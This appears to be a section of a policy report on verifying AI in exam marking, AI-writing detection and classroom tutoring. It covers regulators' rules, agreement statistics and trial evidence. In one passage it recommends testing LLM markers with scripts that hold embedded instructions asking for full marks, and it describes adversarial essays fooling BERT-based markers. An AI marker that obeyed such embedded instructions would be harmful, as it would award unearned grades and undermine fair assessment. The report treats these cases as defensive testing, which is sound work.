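| FDA authorisation | Binding | The developer tests performance before sale, to an extent that depends on the route | Software outside the device definition |
| FDA discussion paper | None | The developer would run benchmarks, clinical tests and monitoring | Every tool, unless the FDA turns the ideas into policy |
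| UK device law | Binding | The manufacturer holds clinical evidence and collects safety data after sale | Non-devices, and outside review of most class I tools |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Binding in England | Nobody has to meet a set performance figure, but both sides must assess hazards | Weak evidence behind a complete safety case |
| UK National Commission | None | Manufacturers would report performance throughout a product's life | Every tool, until the government acts |
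| EU device law | Binding | The manufacturer evaluates clinical evidence before and after sale | General-purpose tools without a medical claim |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | The provider declares accuracy, and the hospital monitors use | Older systems without a significant change in design |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Voluntary | The hospital tests and monitors tools locally | Hospitals that don't adopt it |
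| AMA policies | None outside the association | Independent checks would include audits | Every tool, unless lawmakers or hospitals adopt the policies |

Before the proposals become law, a hospital can make the relevant parts of the FDA's ten tests a condition of purchase, require the supplier to publish results for each new version, and reserve the right to run its own silent trial. It would still have to set the pass marks itself, because none of these rules contains a minimum sensitivity for a chatbot that tells patients whether they need emergency care.

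## Verifying AI that marks exams

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, does not let an exam board use AI as the only marker of a student's work (Ofqual, 2024), which is a simpler and stricter rule than the medical regulators apply. The board in Example B, which wants software to mark 50,000 essay scripts, would break that rule if no examiner judged them. Some American states, by contrast, already leave most of their essay marking to software.

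### Why matching human marks is not enough

No test can confirm an essay's mark the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, so developers usually report how closely their system's marks match those of examiners. But examiners disagree. Several marks can be legitimate when an essay is marked against descriptions of different levels of performance, and exam boards often treat a senior examiner's mark as definitive. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper Ofqual published in January, cites guidance from the American testing company ETS on how to interpret these disagreements. Two examiners differ because each has individual quirks, but a program may also differ from them systematically, in the same direction on every script of a certain kind.

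A program trained on examiners' marks can match those marks by sharing the examiners' biases, such as a preference for long essays. A general-purpose language model that has never seen the marks won't inherit those biases, although it may have others. A test of agreement would penalise it for being fairer than the examiners.

Programs can also give the right marks for the wrong reasons. Good essays tend to be longer than bad ones, so length predicts marks fairly well until students find out that it counts. Williamson quotes other researchers' warning that high correlations are possible "even when humans and machines focus on different features". Training can make this worse by giving most weight to features the program measures accurately, such as spelling, and little to those it measures badly, such as the quality of an argument.

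An exam board has to decide whether to claim that its marking program predicts examiners' marks, complements their judgement, replicates it or improves on it. Agreement with examiners' marks by itself supports only the claim of prediction. It can't show that the program is better than examiners, because a better program would disagree with them whenever they were wrong.

### The validity argument

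A validity argument is the reasoning and evidence that a mark measures the knowledge or skill it is meant to measure. The table sets one out for Example B, from the student's answer to the use of the grade. It adapts a framework by Shaw and Crisp, which Williamson uses as a reference point, and adds a step for reading the script.

| Step | What has to be true | Evidence | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
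| 1. Question to answer | The question makes students show the intended skill | Expert review of questions and answers | Students reproduce a memorised essay |
| 2. Answer to text | The program receives what the student wrote | Transcripts checked against the handwriting | The software corrects spelling mistakes that should cost marks |
| 3. Text to mark | The mark reflects the quality of the answer | Agreement with examiners, tests with altered scripts, results by subgroup | The program rewards length |
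| 4. Mark to other questions | The student would do about as well on another paper | Marks on other questions from the same syllabus | The paper covers too little of the syllabus |
| 5. Grade to wider ability | The grade indicates competence beyond the exam | Comparison with coursework and other assessments | The student is good only at timed essays |
| 6. Grade to decision | Colleges and employers can rely on the grade | Later results in study or work | A college uses the grade to judge a skill that the exam didn't test |

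Every step has to be reliable, because near-perfect agreement at step 3 is of little use if the program received a faulty transcript at step 2. This matters in England because most scripts are handwritten. Williamson notes that handwriting recognition based on language models can replace unusual words with common ones and correct apparent errors.

Step 3 is especially difficult for newer systems. Older essay-marking programs combined features chosen by experts, such as the range of vocabulary, and experts could inspect how much each one counted. This is hard to do with a large neural network. Ofqual requires marking to take account of all the admissible evidence, but a board might not know if its program had ignored the second half of an answer. The board could test for this by replacing the second half of some good answers with nonsense and checking that the marks fell.

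Asking a language model to explain its marks is a less reliable check. Naismith and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, warned in 2023 that GPT-4's explanations might be rationalisations of marks that depended on irrelevant features.

Evidence that a program marks one exam accurately may not apply to the next. Boards in England write new questions for each exam and rarely try them out beforehand, so there are no marked answers for a program to learn from. A language model can work from the mark scheme alone, but its accuracy can vary from question to question, and Schneider and colleagues, in another study that Williamson discusses, recommend checking it on each new exam. Examiners would then have to mark some of the scripts first, which the researchers admit removes much of the benefit. The evidence is easier to gather for English-language tests, which set the same kinds of task to similar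 candidates year after year.

### Measuring agreement

Exact agreement is the share of scripts to which the program and the examiner give the same mark. It counts a difference of one mark as just as bad as a difference of ten. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises large disagreements more, by squaring each difference, and allows for agreement that would happen by chance:

QWK = 1 − (sum of squared differences observed ÷ sum expected by chance)

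A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose an examiner and two programs mark the same 100 essays from 1 to 3, and each gives 25 ones, 50 twos and 25 threes. If a program's marks were unrelated to the examiner's, about 50 essays would differ by one mark and 12.5 by two. The sum of squared differences expected by chance is therefore 50 × 1² + 12.5 × 2² = 100.

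| | Program X | Program Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark as the examiner | 80 | 80 |
| One mark apart | 20 | 0 |
| Two marks apart | 0 | 20 |
| Sum of squared differences | 20 | 80 |
| QWK | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Both programs have 80% exact agreement, but Program Y gives the top mark to some of the worst essays and the bottom mark to some of the best.

The standardised mean difference shows whether a program is generally too generous or too harsh. It is the program's average mark minus the examiners' average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the examiners' marks.

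Three ETS researchers published the best-known thresholds for these measures in 2012. QWK and the correlation with human marks should each be at least 0.70. Agreement between program and human should be no more than 0.10 below agreement between two humans. The standardised mean difference should be no more than 0.15 in either direction, or 0.10 for any subgroup. The researchers proposed these thresholds for programs that work alongside human markers, and suggested that a program marking alone might need stricter ones.

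#### One mark too many

Suppose Example B's exam is out of 60, the standard deviation is 12 marks, and the program gives every script exactly one mark more than an examiner would. The correlation between the program's marks and the examiner's is 1, because adding the same number to every mark doesn't change the correlation. QWK is above 0.99, and the standardised mean difference is 1 ÷ 12, or about 0.08. The program therefore passes every ETS threshold even though every mark it gives is one too high.

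If a program gives each of 50,000 candidates one mark too many, and 4% of them should have been one mark below a grade boundary, 2,000 gain a grade they didn't earn. A board that sets its boundaries after marking could cancel the error by raising each boundary by one mark, but only if the program marked every script. If examiners marked half of them, about 1,000 candidates would gain a grade only because the program marked their scripts. Raising the boundaries would then unfairly lower the grades of some candidates marked by examiners.

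A fixed cut-off for quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement between markers, can mislead because QWK depends on how widely marks are spread. The same marking errors look less serious in a group with a wide range of ability. A fixed cut-off also ignores the stakes of the exam. According to Williamson, ETS's 2022 guidance says that there is generally no single acceptable threshold, and that testers should justify one for each assessment and its use. The exam board should set its threshold before seeing the results, and should include a limit on how many candidates would get a different grade.

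### Subgroups and attempts to game the marker

An average can also hide unfairness to a small group. Suppose the program marks 5,000 candidates with English as a second language 1.8 marks too low on average, and the other 45,000 candidates 0.2 marks too high. The overall average difference is zero, but the standardised mean difference for the smaller group is −0.15, which is outside the ETS limit for subgroups.

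The board then has to find out why. The program may be penalising grammar in a history exam where grammar shouldn't count, or the examiners may have been too lenient. Johnson and Zhang, whose 2024 study Williamson describes, had GPT-4o mark essays without giving it any marked examples. They compared the gaps between AI and human marks across racial and ethnic groups, both directly and after adjusting for students' estimated true scores, and found differences. The model was better at predicting a writer's ethnicity than the essay's score, and they couldn't determine which features of the essays were responsible. GPT-4o is now old, but a board would need to repeat the check on any newer model.

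Students may also write for the program instead of a reader. Lottridge and colleagues found that marking systems built on BERT, an early language model from Google, were more easily fooled than an older kind of program. The BERT systems gave undeserved marks to essays with shuffled words, essays on the wrong topic and nonsense in complex language, all of which most examiners would spot immediately.

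An exam board can test an AI marker by altering ordinary scripts. Repeating a paragraph, shuffling the sentences or adding impressive but irrelevant quotations should not raise the mark. Other changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym, should not affect it at all. If the marker is a language model, the board should also try scripts that contain instructions to the marker, such as a request for full marks.

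The board needs to repeat these tests each year after launch and have examiners read some of the highest-scoring scripts, because students write differently once they know that a machine will mark their work. The ETS researchers warned in 2012 that a trial may be misleading if its conditions don't match those of the real exam.

### What Ofqual allows

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that AI could not be the sole marker. One reason is that its rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that AI alone can't meet that definition, and that the ban also covers work marked by schools and colleges. The ban is also a precaution, because Ofqual considers the risks of bias, inaccuracy and unexplained marks unacceptable when results affect a student's opportunities.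 Computer marking that follows fixed rules set by experts, such as an answer key, doesn't count as AI under this policy.

Exam boards have to follow Ofqual's conditions. Ofqual told a House of Commons committee that it had taken 26 enforcement actions in 2025, for breaches of all kinds.

The rule doesn't specify how much a person must do. Williamson cites a legal argument that AI is the real decision-maker if a person routinely approves its marks without challenging them. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* tells assessors that they remain fully accountable for their marks when they use AI tools. An accountable examiner can still miss an error, so the board should test its examiners by giving them some deliberately wrong marks to check.

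The working paper compares several ways of combining people and AI:

| Arrangement | Possible advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks, and examiners check a sample | Saves the most time | One unexplained error could mean re-marking every script |
| AI marks, and an examiner reviews every script | Produces useful data for research | Saves no time, and the AI's mark may sway the examiner |
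| AI and an examiner mark separately, and a large difference triggers a review | The examiner doesn't see the AI's mark first | Reviews may affect some groups of students more than others |
| AI marks most scripts, and examiners mark the difficult ones | Directs examiners to where they are most needed | Students are in effect marked by different criteria |
| AI and examiners each mark different qualities of the same script | Each can do what it does best | Both may reward the same quality |

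Ofqual particularly supports using AI for quality assurance, as in the third arrangement, and welcomes its use in training examiners. Quality assurance is a sensible place to start because a bad AI mark leads to an unnecessary review instead of a wrong grade. However, this check will miss errors that the AI and the examiner share, since nobody reviews a script when their marks agree.

Williamson concludes that current evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications. The evidence has to be specific to the qualification, its candidates and its types of question. She doesn't rule out AI marking in the future, and accepts that there are principled arguments for it under the right conditions. Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs in the same month that AI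 was not yet ready to mark GCSEs and A levels.

#### The July 2026 update

On 16 July 2026, at the request of three government ministers, Ofqual updated its policy on regulating the use of AI. The summary now gives more prominence to efficiency, productivity and growth, but Ofqual described its regulatory approach as unchanged, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The five objectives are still fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. The policy has one part on exam boards' use of AI and another on students' use.

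Ofqual says its AI policy update explains how it will enable safe innovation, keep its rules proportionate and continue to manage risks. The update covers exam design and delivery as well as marking, according to RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment*. RM, which sells assessment software, concludes that exam boards still can't rely on AI alone to supervise candidates remotely. It also says some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's rules seem to permit.

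#### The case for moving faster

The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* welcomes the policy but argues that it is "time to move from policy to practice". The association, whose members include exam boards and technology companies, points out that human markers get tired and their standards drift, which is why boards already use second marking and statistical checks. It thinks AI should be judged on whether it can make this whole process more accurate and fairer, not on whether it is perfect.

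The same argument supports comparing a symptom checker with nurses, and it is a good one. A student gains nothing from a human marker who is less accurate than the available software. The association also wants regulators and boards to collect evidence from real use, which would help fill the gap Williamson identifies.

Its main example is weaker. In one project, AI agreed with carefully checked human marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of answers, and the system sent answers to a person when its confidence was low. The association doesn't name the project, say how many answers went to a person, or describe the questions. If 91% of students answered a one-mark question correctly, a program that gave everyone the mark would also have 91% agreement, but its kappa would be zero.

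### Automated scoring in American states

New Jersey uses machines to mark exams much more than England does. Machines alone scored about 90% of the essays on its state tests and exit exams in one recent year, according to a state spokesperson quoted by the newsletter ClassCloud. For the state's new adaptive tests, the testing company Cambium expected to send about 25% of responses to human markers.

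State tests often matter more to schools than to individual pupils, which may partly explain why officials accept automated scoring. But New Jersey also uses it for exit exams, which matter a lot to individual pupils.

#### The Massachusetts error

In 2025 an automated system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the Massachusetts state tests (MCAS). Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the state education department blamed a temporary technical problem. The department said this affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. The published figures are inconsistent, because 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

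ClassCloud reports that a third-grade teacher in Lowell caught the error, not the state or Cognia, the company responsible for the scoring. The teacher noticed odd scores in mid-July, when districts had received preliminary results and could still query them. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, read the three essays. Two scores seemed to be off by one and two points. The third essay had scored zero, and she gave it six out of seven. Essays in that grade earn up to four points for ideas and three for written English, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. Cognia investigated, rescored the affected essays and checked random batches of others, and the problem was resolved in early August.

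The error affected only 0.19% of essays, so it would have lowered exact agreement by at most 0.2 percentage points. A board monitoring only exact agreement would probably not have noticed. jimkang, in *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, complains that people look at only 10% of the students' work. A random 10% sample would have contained 75,000 essays, about 140 of them affected, and these could easily have been lost among ordinary scoring disagreements. Counting differences of four points or more would have been a better way to detect the error, although it would have missed two of the three Lowell essays.

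Large scoring errors can happen without AI. In 2000, a contractor's mistake gave more than 47,000 Minnesota students the wrong score on a mathematics test. *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes* (Bowman, 2000) reports that the state told 7,930 of them they had failed when they had passed, and that 54 final-year students were wrongly denied diplomas. Any central scoring system can repeat one fault thousands of times, so the checks should cover the whole process, not just the AI.

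### Re-marking a sample and hearing appeals

Example B's board could have examiners re-mark 500 randomly chosen scripts without seeing the program's marks. If the program's marks typically differ from the examiners' by about three marks either way, the board could estimate the average difference to within about 0.26 marks and would easily detect a program that gave everyone one mark too many.

The same sample could easily miss rare faults. If the program failed as often as the Massachusetts system, about 93 of the 50,000 scripts would have wrong marks, and there would be a 39% chance that the sample contained none of them. Examiners should therefore also re-mark suspicious scripts, such as those that scored zero or far below the candidate's marks on other papers. The board should report the two sets of results separately, because a sample of suspicious scripts will exaggerate the overall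 error rate.

When examiners find a wrong mark, the board has to decide how many other scripts to re-mark. If the program confused two similar names in a history question, for example, the board can search for scripts with those names. If nobody can explain the error, the safest remedy is for people to re-mark every script, and the board may not have enough examiners to do that before results day. Williamson also worries that boards will lose expertise if fewer teachers work as examiners. A board that plans to rely on AI should keep enough trained examiners to take over the marking if the AI fails.

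Appeals let students get individual errors corrected, as the Massachusetts query period did. But they measure the error rate poorly. None of the 2,000 candidates who gained a grade from the extra mark would have reason to appeal, and students who lost one might not realise it or know how to complain. An examiner who hears an appeal should mark the work without first seeing the program's mark or explanation. When several appeals succeed, the board should look for a common cause.

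### AI-writing detectors

Exam boards and schools also use AI to judge whether students wrote their own work, and a false alarm can do serious harm. Tes' *Ofqual* (2026) reported in November that students who use AI in coursework without disclosing it could lose a whole GCSE or A level.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written work and wrongly flags only 1% of honest work. If 50,000 students each submit one piece, the results depend on how many cheat:

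| Share of students who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest students flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 495 | 45% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 475 | 81% |
| 20% | 8,000 | 400 | 95% |

In each case the detector wrongly flags at least 400 honest students. If cheating is rare, most of the students it flags are innocent. The risk also accumulates, so an honest student who submits ten pieces of work has almost a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if the errors are independent.

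Real false-positive rates may be much higher than 1% for some students. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers of English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, perhaps because simpler vocabulary made the writing more predictable. Those detectors are now old, but accuracy on one kind of text may still not carry over to another, as in the Workado case, so a school should ask for results on students like its own before buying a new detector.

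Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), an advice note published in April, tells exam boards to treat AI detectors "as sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants". Boards should also consider the detectors' limitations, including false positives and false negatives, and how people interpret the output. The note explains existing rules without adding new ones, and it sets no maximum error rate for detectors.

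A teacher who follows this advice might look at a flagged student's drafts and earlier work, then ask the student to explain the argument. A second detector would add less, since the same style of writing may fool it too. A flag can also make innocent details look suspicious, so a colleague who doesn't know about the flag could compare the work with the student's supervised writing.

Ofqual's note puts as much emphasis on prevention. Boards can supervise more of the work, restrict internet access or set more specific tasks, and may have to replace an assessment they can't protect. Dyson (2026), in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, reports that Ofqual also intends to examine plans for written coursework in reformed qualifications much more closely. These changes need a validity argument too. For example, if a board blocks internet access to stop students using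 AI, it may no longer be able to assess how well they do research.

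## Verifying AI tutors and classroom tools

An exam board can judge a marking program by its marks, but a school that buys an AI tutor needs to know what pupils can do without it. Suppliers usually offer other figures, such as minutes of use, survey ratings and scores on exercises done with the tutor's help.

Scores achieved with a tutor are the least informative, because they combine the pupil's work with the tutor's. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, review 14 trials that tested students without AI. In one, young novice programmers who practised with an AI coding assistant did 1.67 standard deviations better during training than those without it, which is an enormous gap. On a test without the assistant straight afterwards, they did no better. (For scale, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the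 group to about the 58th percentile.)

Students are also poor judges of what they have learned. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, with or without AI, and tested them all a week later without AI. Students who had studied without AI guessed that using it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 3.9 points.

Measures of satisfaction and engagement can fail to detect real learning as well as exaggerate it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, but course evaluations and activity records showed no detectable change.

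The test should also come some time after the lesson, because a test on the same day partly measures material students will soon forget. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, the AI group's advantage was 7.2 points immediately after studying and 3.9 a week later. About seven students had AI do the work for them. They handed in much better essays than the group without AI, but their advantage had vanished when they wrote unaided a week later. This is weak evidence on its own, because there were so few of these students and they had chosen to use AI that way.

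### The Turkish mathematics trial

The best-known evidence that an AI tutor can harm learning comes from a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students in autumn 2023. About 50 classes each had four 90-minute sessions, covering roughly 15% of the term's mathematics.

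In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books, laptops or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers varied only the practice period. One group of classes had their notes and textbook. A second group also had a plain GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third had a guarded tutor built on the same model. Teachers had given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

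An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results from which these average scores come:

| | Practice, with any AI available | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made almost no difference to exam scores. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both tools a great success. Asking the students would also have misled it, because those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

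The chatbot's mistakes don't seem to explain the harm. The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time when asked for the answer. But on problems where its reasoning was often wrong, students lost marks mainly in practice and lost few further marks on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a "crutch". If so, a more accurate model would not fix the problem and might make copying more tempting.

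The trial has limits that matter to a buyer. Students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so it did not measure what they remembered a month later. Only the AI groups had laptops, which may have distracted some students. The guarded tutor differed from the plain one in both the hints and the teachers' solutions, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The guarded tutor avoided harm but produced no benefit, with a confidence interval for its effect on the exam from about three points lower to two points higher.

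### Trials that found a benefit

Tutor CoPilot gives suggestions to human tutors, not to pupils. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly gave the tool to about half of 783 online tutors, who taught mathematics to 1,013 American pupils over seven weeks. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass a short test on the lesson's topic. For pupils of the lower-rated tutors, the gain was up to 9 points. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year.

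The researchers had preregistered a different main outcome, pupils' end-of-year mathematics scores. They dropped it because pupils moved between tutors with and without the tool, so few consistently had one or the other. Their reason is plausible, and readers can judge it because the original plan is public. But the remaining result covers only learning within a session. The researchers roughly estimate that a full year with Tutor CoPilot might raise end-of-year test scores by a tiny 0.024 standard deviations.

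In 2025, Google and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, tested a supervised AI tutor with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools (LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*). Pupils who answered a question wrongly got either a pre-written hint or a chat. In some chats, a human tutor worked alone. In the others, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted each message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it.

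The most useful outcome was whether pupils then got the first question of the next topic right. They did so 66.2% of the time after a LearnLM chat, 60.7% after a chat with a tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors could easily be smaller, with an interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial also didn't test LearnLM unsupervised. Tutors changed about a quarter of its messages, most often because its questions were going on too long and frustrating the pupil.

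The trial's safety figures have a similar gap. The team reports no harmful content and five factual errors in 3,617 drafted messages. But the tutors' review for errors covered the messages they had edited or rewritten, so the five errors would not include any mistake a tutor approved without noticing.

#### Larger trials from 2026

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that is closer to what a school would want to see. Researchers randomly assigned 48 classrooms, with 1,763 pupils, to normal mathematics lessons or to lessons that used Gemini's Guided Learning feature about half the time. Pupils worked in pairs, and teachers planned and led the lessons. An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

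After about eight weeks, the Gemini classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the comparison classes, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. If gains rose linearly with starting score, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. The comparison classes had no tablets, so the trial measures the combined effect of devices, planned lessons and AI.

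Li and colleagues' trial is larger still, but it isn't evidence for any particular product. The instructors built 33 types of tool, including practice tutors and role-plays with simulated companies, and the trial was too small to show which worked. The courses were mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics.

What a result means also depends on the comparison group. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, where personalising the order of problems raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations. Both groups had an AI tutor, so the result shows the benefit of personalising the order but not whether the tutor itself helped.

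#### Why the results differ

How students use a tutor seems to matter more than which model it runs on. The two Turkish tools used the same model but had very different effects. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered students away from asking for answers, for example with a tutor that withholds them. The steering raised later test scores in four. But restrictions are not always necessary. In Contractor and Reyes's own study, students who used ordinary ChatGPT learned more than the group without it, probably because most asked it to explain things.

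Averages across studies hide much of this variation. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of generative AI in mathematics teaching, includes one study of 86 secondary pupils with an effect of −0.40 and another of 60 with an effect of +1.56. A supplier can find a small study to support almost any claim, so a school should ask for trials of the product it is buying.

### Harms besides wrong answers

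An AI tutor that never makes a mathematical error can still harm pupils. The table gives a possible measure and stopping rule for each of five harms. The numbers are suggestions, and a school should set its own before pupils start using the tool.

| Harm | Measure | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Unaided tests each half-term, compared with similar classes that don't use the tutor | Suspend the tutor if its users are more than 0.2 standard deviations behind on two tests in a row |
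| Unsafe content | 300 varied attempts to obtain it, including misspellings and other languages, repeated after each update | Suspend access after any sexual content or encouragement of self-harm, until the supplier fixes the fault and the tool passes a retest |
| Poor response to distress | 59 staged messages from invented pupils who hint at abuse or self-harm | Suspend unsupervised use if the tutor misses one, or if staff don't receive the alert |
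| Privacy loss | Test accounts with invented personal details, and a request to delete them | Stop at once if the details reach anyone whom the contract doesn't name, or if the supplier can't delete them |
| Worse results for some groups | Unaided scores by starting level, first language and special educational needs | Withdraw the tutor from any group that does worse with it than without it on two tests in a row |

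With 30 pupils in each group, chance alone would put the tutor's users at least 0.2 standard deviations behind on more than one test in five, so the first rule requires a second test. The rules for unsafe content and distress apply after a single failure, because one failure reveals a fault. Passing all 300 attempts rules out a failure rate of about 1% or more, and passing all 59 messages rules out a rate of about 5% or more, but only for messages like those in the test.

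Dependence can affect effort as well as knowledge. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading, then made them less persistent when they had to work alone. A school could record how long pupils work unaided on a hard problem before giving up, and whether they stop asking teachers for help. In Li and colleagues' interviews, about a quarter of the instructors noticed changes in how students used human support, such as fewer visits to office hours.

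Measuring some of these harms makes others worse. To detect distress, a tutor has to analyse what pupils write, and staff have to receive some of it. A school should therefore limit who can read the alerts and how long the supplier keeps the conversations, and tell pupils that what they write is not confidential.

### What authorities require

#### England

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* is guidance on product safety standards for companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges in England. The department first published the standards in January 2025 and added four more in January 2026, covering cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation.

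Some of the standards are unusually specific. A tutor should start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should detect when pupils ask it to do their work and tell teachers when this happens, and it should also report how long each pupil uses it. It should alert the school's safeguarding lead to possible signs of harm. Suppliers should avoid giving it a name or character that suggests it is a person, and its messages should generally avoid phrases such as "I think".

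These rules address the fault that Bastani and colleagues found, but they cover the tutor's design, not its effect on learning. The guarded tutor in Turkey would have followed the rule on hints, yet its users learned no more than anyone else. The standards require "robust and transparent evidence" for a supplier's claims and "sufficient testing" of each new version, but they don't define either phrase, set a pass mark or require an unaided test.

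Suppliers can also judge their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), which sells AI tools for teachers, published a table explaining how it meets each standard, and noted that its chief executive and technology chief had helped the department develop them. Oak National Academy, which provides free lesson materials, published *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards* by Urquhart, a member of its staff. Both statements may be accurate, but a school would need test results to know. The department and the University of Oxford are still collecting examples to show what the standards mean in practice, according to the university's *Call for Submissions*.

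#### The United States

The Every Student Succeeds Act, a federal law of 2015, sorts evidence for school programmes into four tiers:

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1, strong | At least one well-designed randomised experiment |
| 2, moderate | At least one well-designed study that compares similar groups without randomising them |
| 3, promising | At least one well-designed study that finds a correlation and adjusts for differences between the groups |
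| 4, demonstrates a rationale | Research that makes a benefit likely, and continuing efforts to study the effects |

The top three tiers require a statistically significant benefit, and schools have to meet one of them to spend certain federal school-improvement money. In its guidance, the US Department of Education also says that studies in the top two tiers should have at least 350 students at more than one site, so the LearnLM trial would be too small for those tiers.

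This is the strictest demand for measured results in any of these rules, but the law accepts an effect on "student outcomes or other relevant outcomes" and doesn't require students to take the test without the product. A supplier could therefore try to qualify with better attendance, or with practice scores like those in Turkey. In tier 4, a supplier needs no result for its own product. A school told that a tutor is "ESSA-aligned" should ask for the tier, the study and the outcome.

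#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act lists several uses of AI in education as high-risk, such as deciding who is admitted, assessing what level of education someone should receive, monitoring students for cheating, and evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a student learns next. A tutor that scores pupils' answers and chooses their next lesson would probably be high-risk, but a chatbot that only answers questions might not be.

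The high-risk duties, which include stating the system's accuracy, will apply to these uses from 2 December 2027. In education, providers can generally carry out the required assessment themselves, and they don't have to show that students learn more. The Act already bans most AI that infers students' emotions from their faces or voices, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

#### Medical education

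An AI tutor for medical students can later affect patients if future doctors learn to rely on it. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) advises medical schools to define success before they introduce an AI tool, name who will review the data, and check the tool monthly at first and then quarterly. Tools that affect assessment or clinical training should have performance thresholds and a procedure for raising concerns.

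This is sensible advice for any school, and much of it costs little. But it is voluntary and lets each institution choose its own measures. The example measures include accuracy, surveys and user engagement as well as effects on clinical reasoning, so a medical school could follow the advice and never test its students without the tool.

#### Measured results or a supplier's word

| Rule | Legal force | Must anyone measure learning? | Who judges the evidence |
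|---|---|---|---|
| English product safety standards | Guidance | Only to support a claim about learning | Usually the supplier, unless the school checks |
| US evidence tiers 1 to 3 | A condition of some federal funding | Yes, or another relevant outcome | The state or school district |
| US evidence tier 4 | Enough for some other programmes | Not before purchase | The state or school district |
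| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 | No, but the provider must state accuracy | Mostly the provider |
| AAMC guidance | Voluntary | Only if the institution chooses to | The institution |

### Purchase conditions for a school

A school can ask for more than any of these rules by putting it in the contract. Six conditions would cover most of what it needs:

1. The supplier names the version of the tutor, including the underlying model and its instructions, and gives half a term's notice of any change.
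2. The supplier discloses every trial of the tutor, including unfavourable ones, with any plan that the researchers registered beforehand.
3. At least one trial compared pupils of a similar age with others who had normal teaching, and tested them all without AI a week or more after the last session.
4. The supplier gives results by starting level, first language and special educational needs, with the number of pupils in each group.
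5. The supplier reports any serious incident, at any school, within two working days, and states each term how many incidents there were and how many pupils used the tutor.
6. The school can leave without a penalty if the tutor triggers a stopping rule. The supplier then returns the pupils' data and deletes its own copy within 30 days.

The second condition is easier to enforce when the plan is public. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments, describes the design of the Sierra Leone trial, so a school can compare the plan with the published results. Few new products will meet the third condition. If a tutor doesn't, the school could buy it for one term, for some classes only, and make the supplier help run the missing test. A small school may lack the bargaining power to insist on all six conditions, but a school district or a group of schools that buys together will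 probably have it.

### Are trials too slow?

Suppliers can reasonably object that a trial tests a product that no longer exists by the time the results appear. The LearnLM trial ended in June 2025, and the paper published that December recommended using Gemini 2.5 Pro instead for replications.

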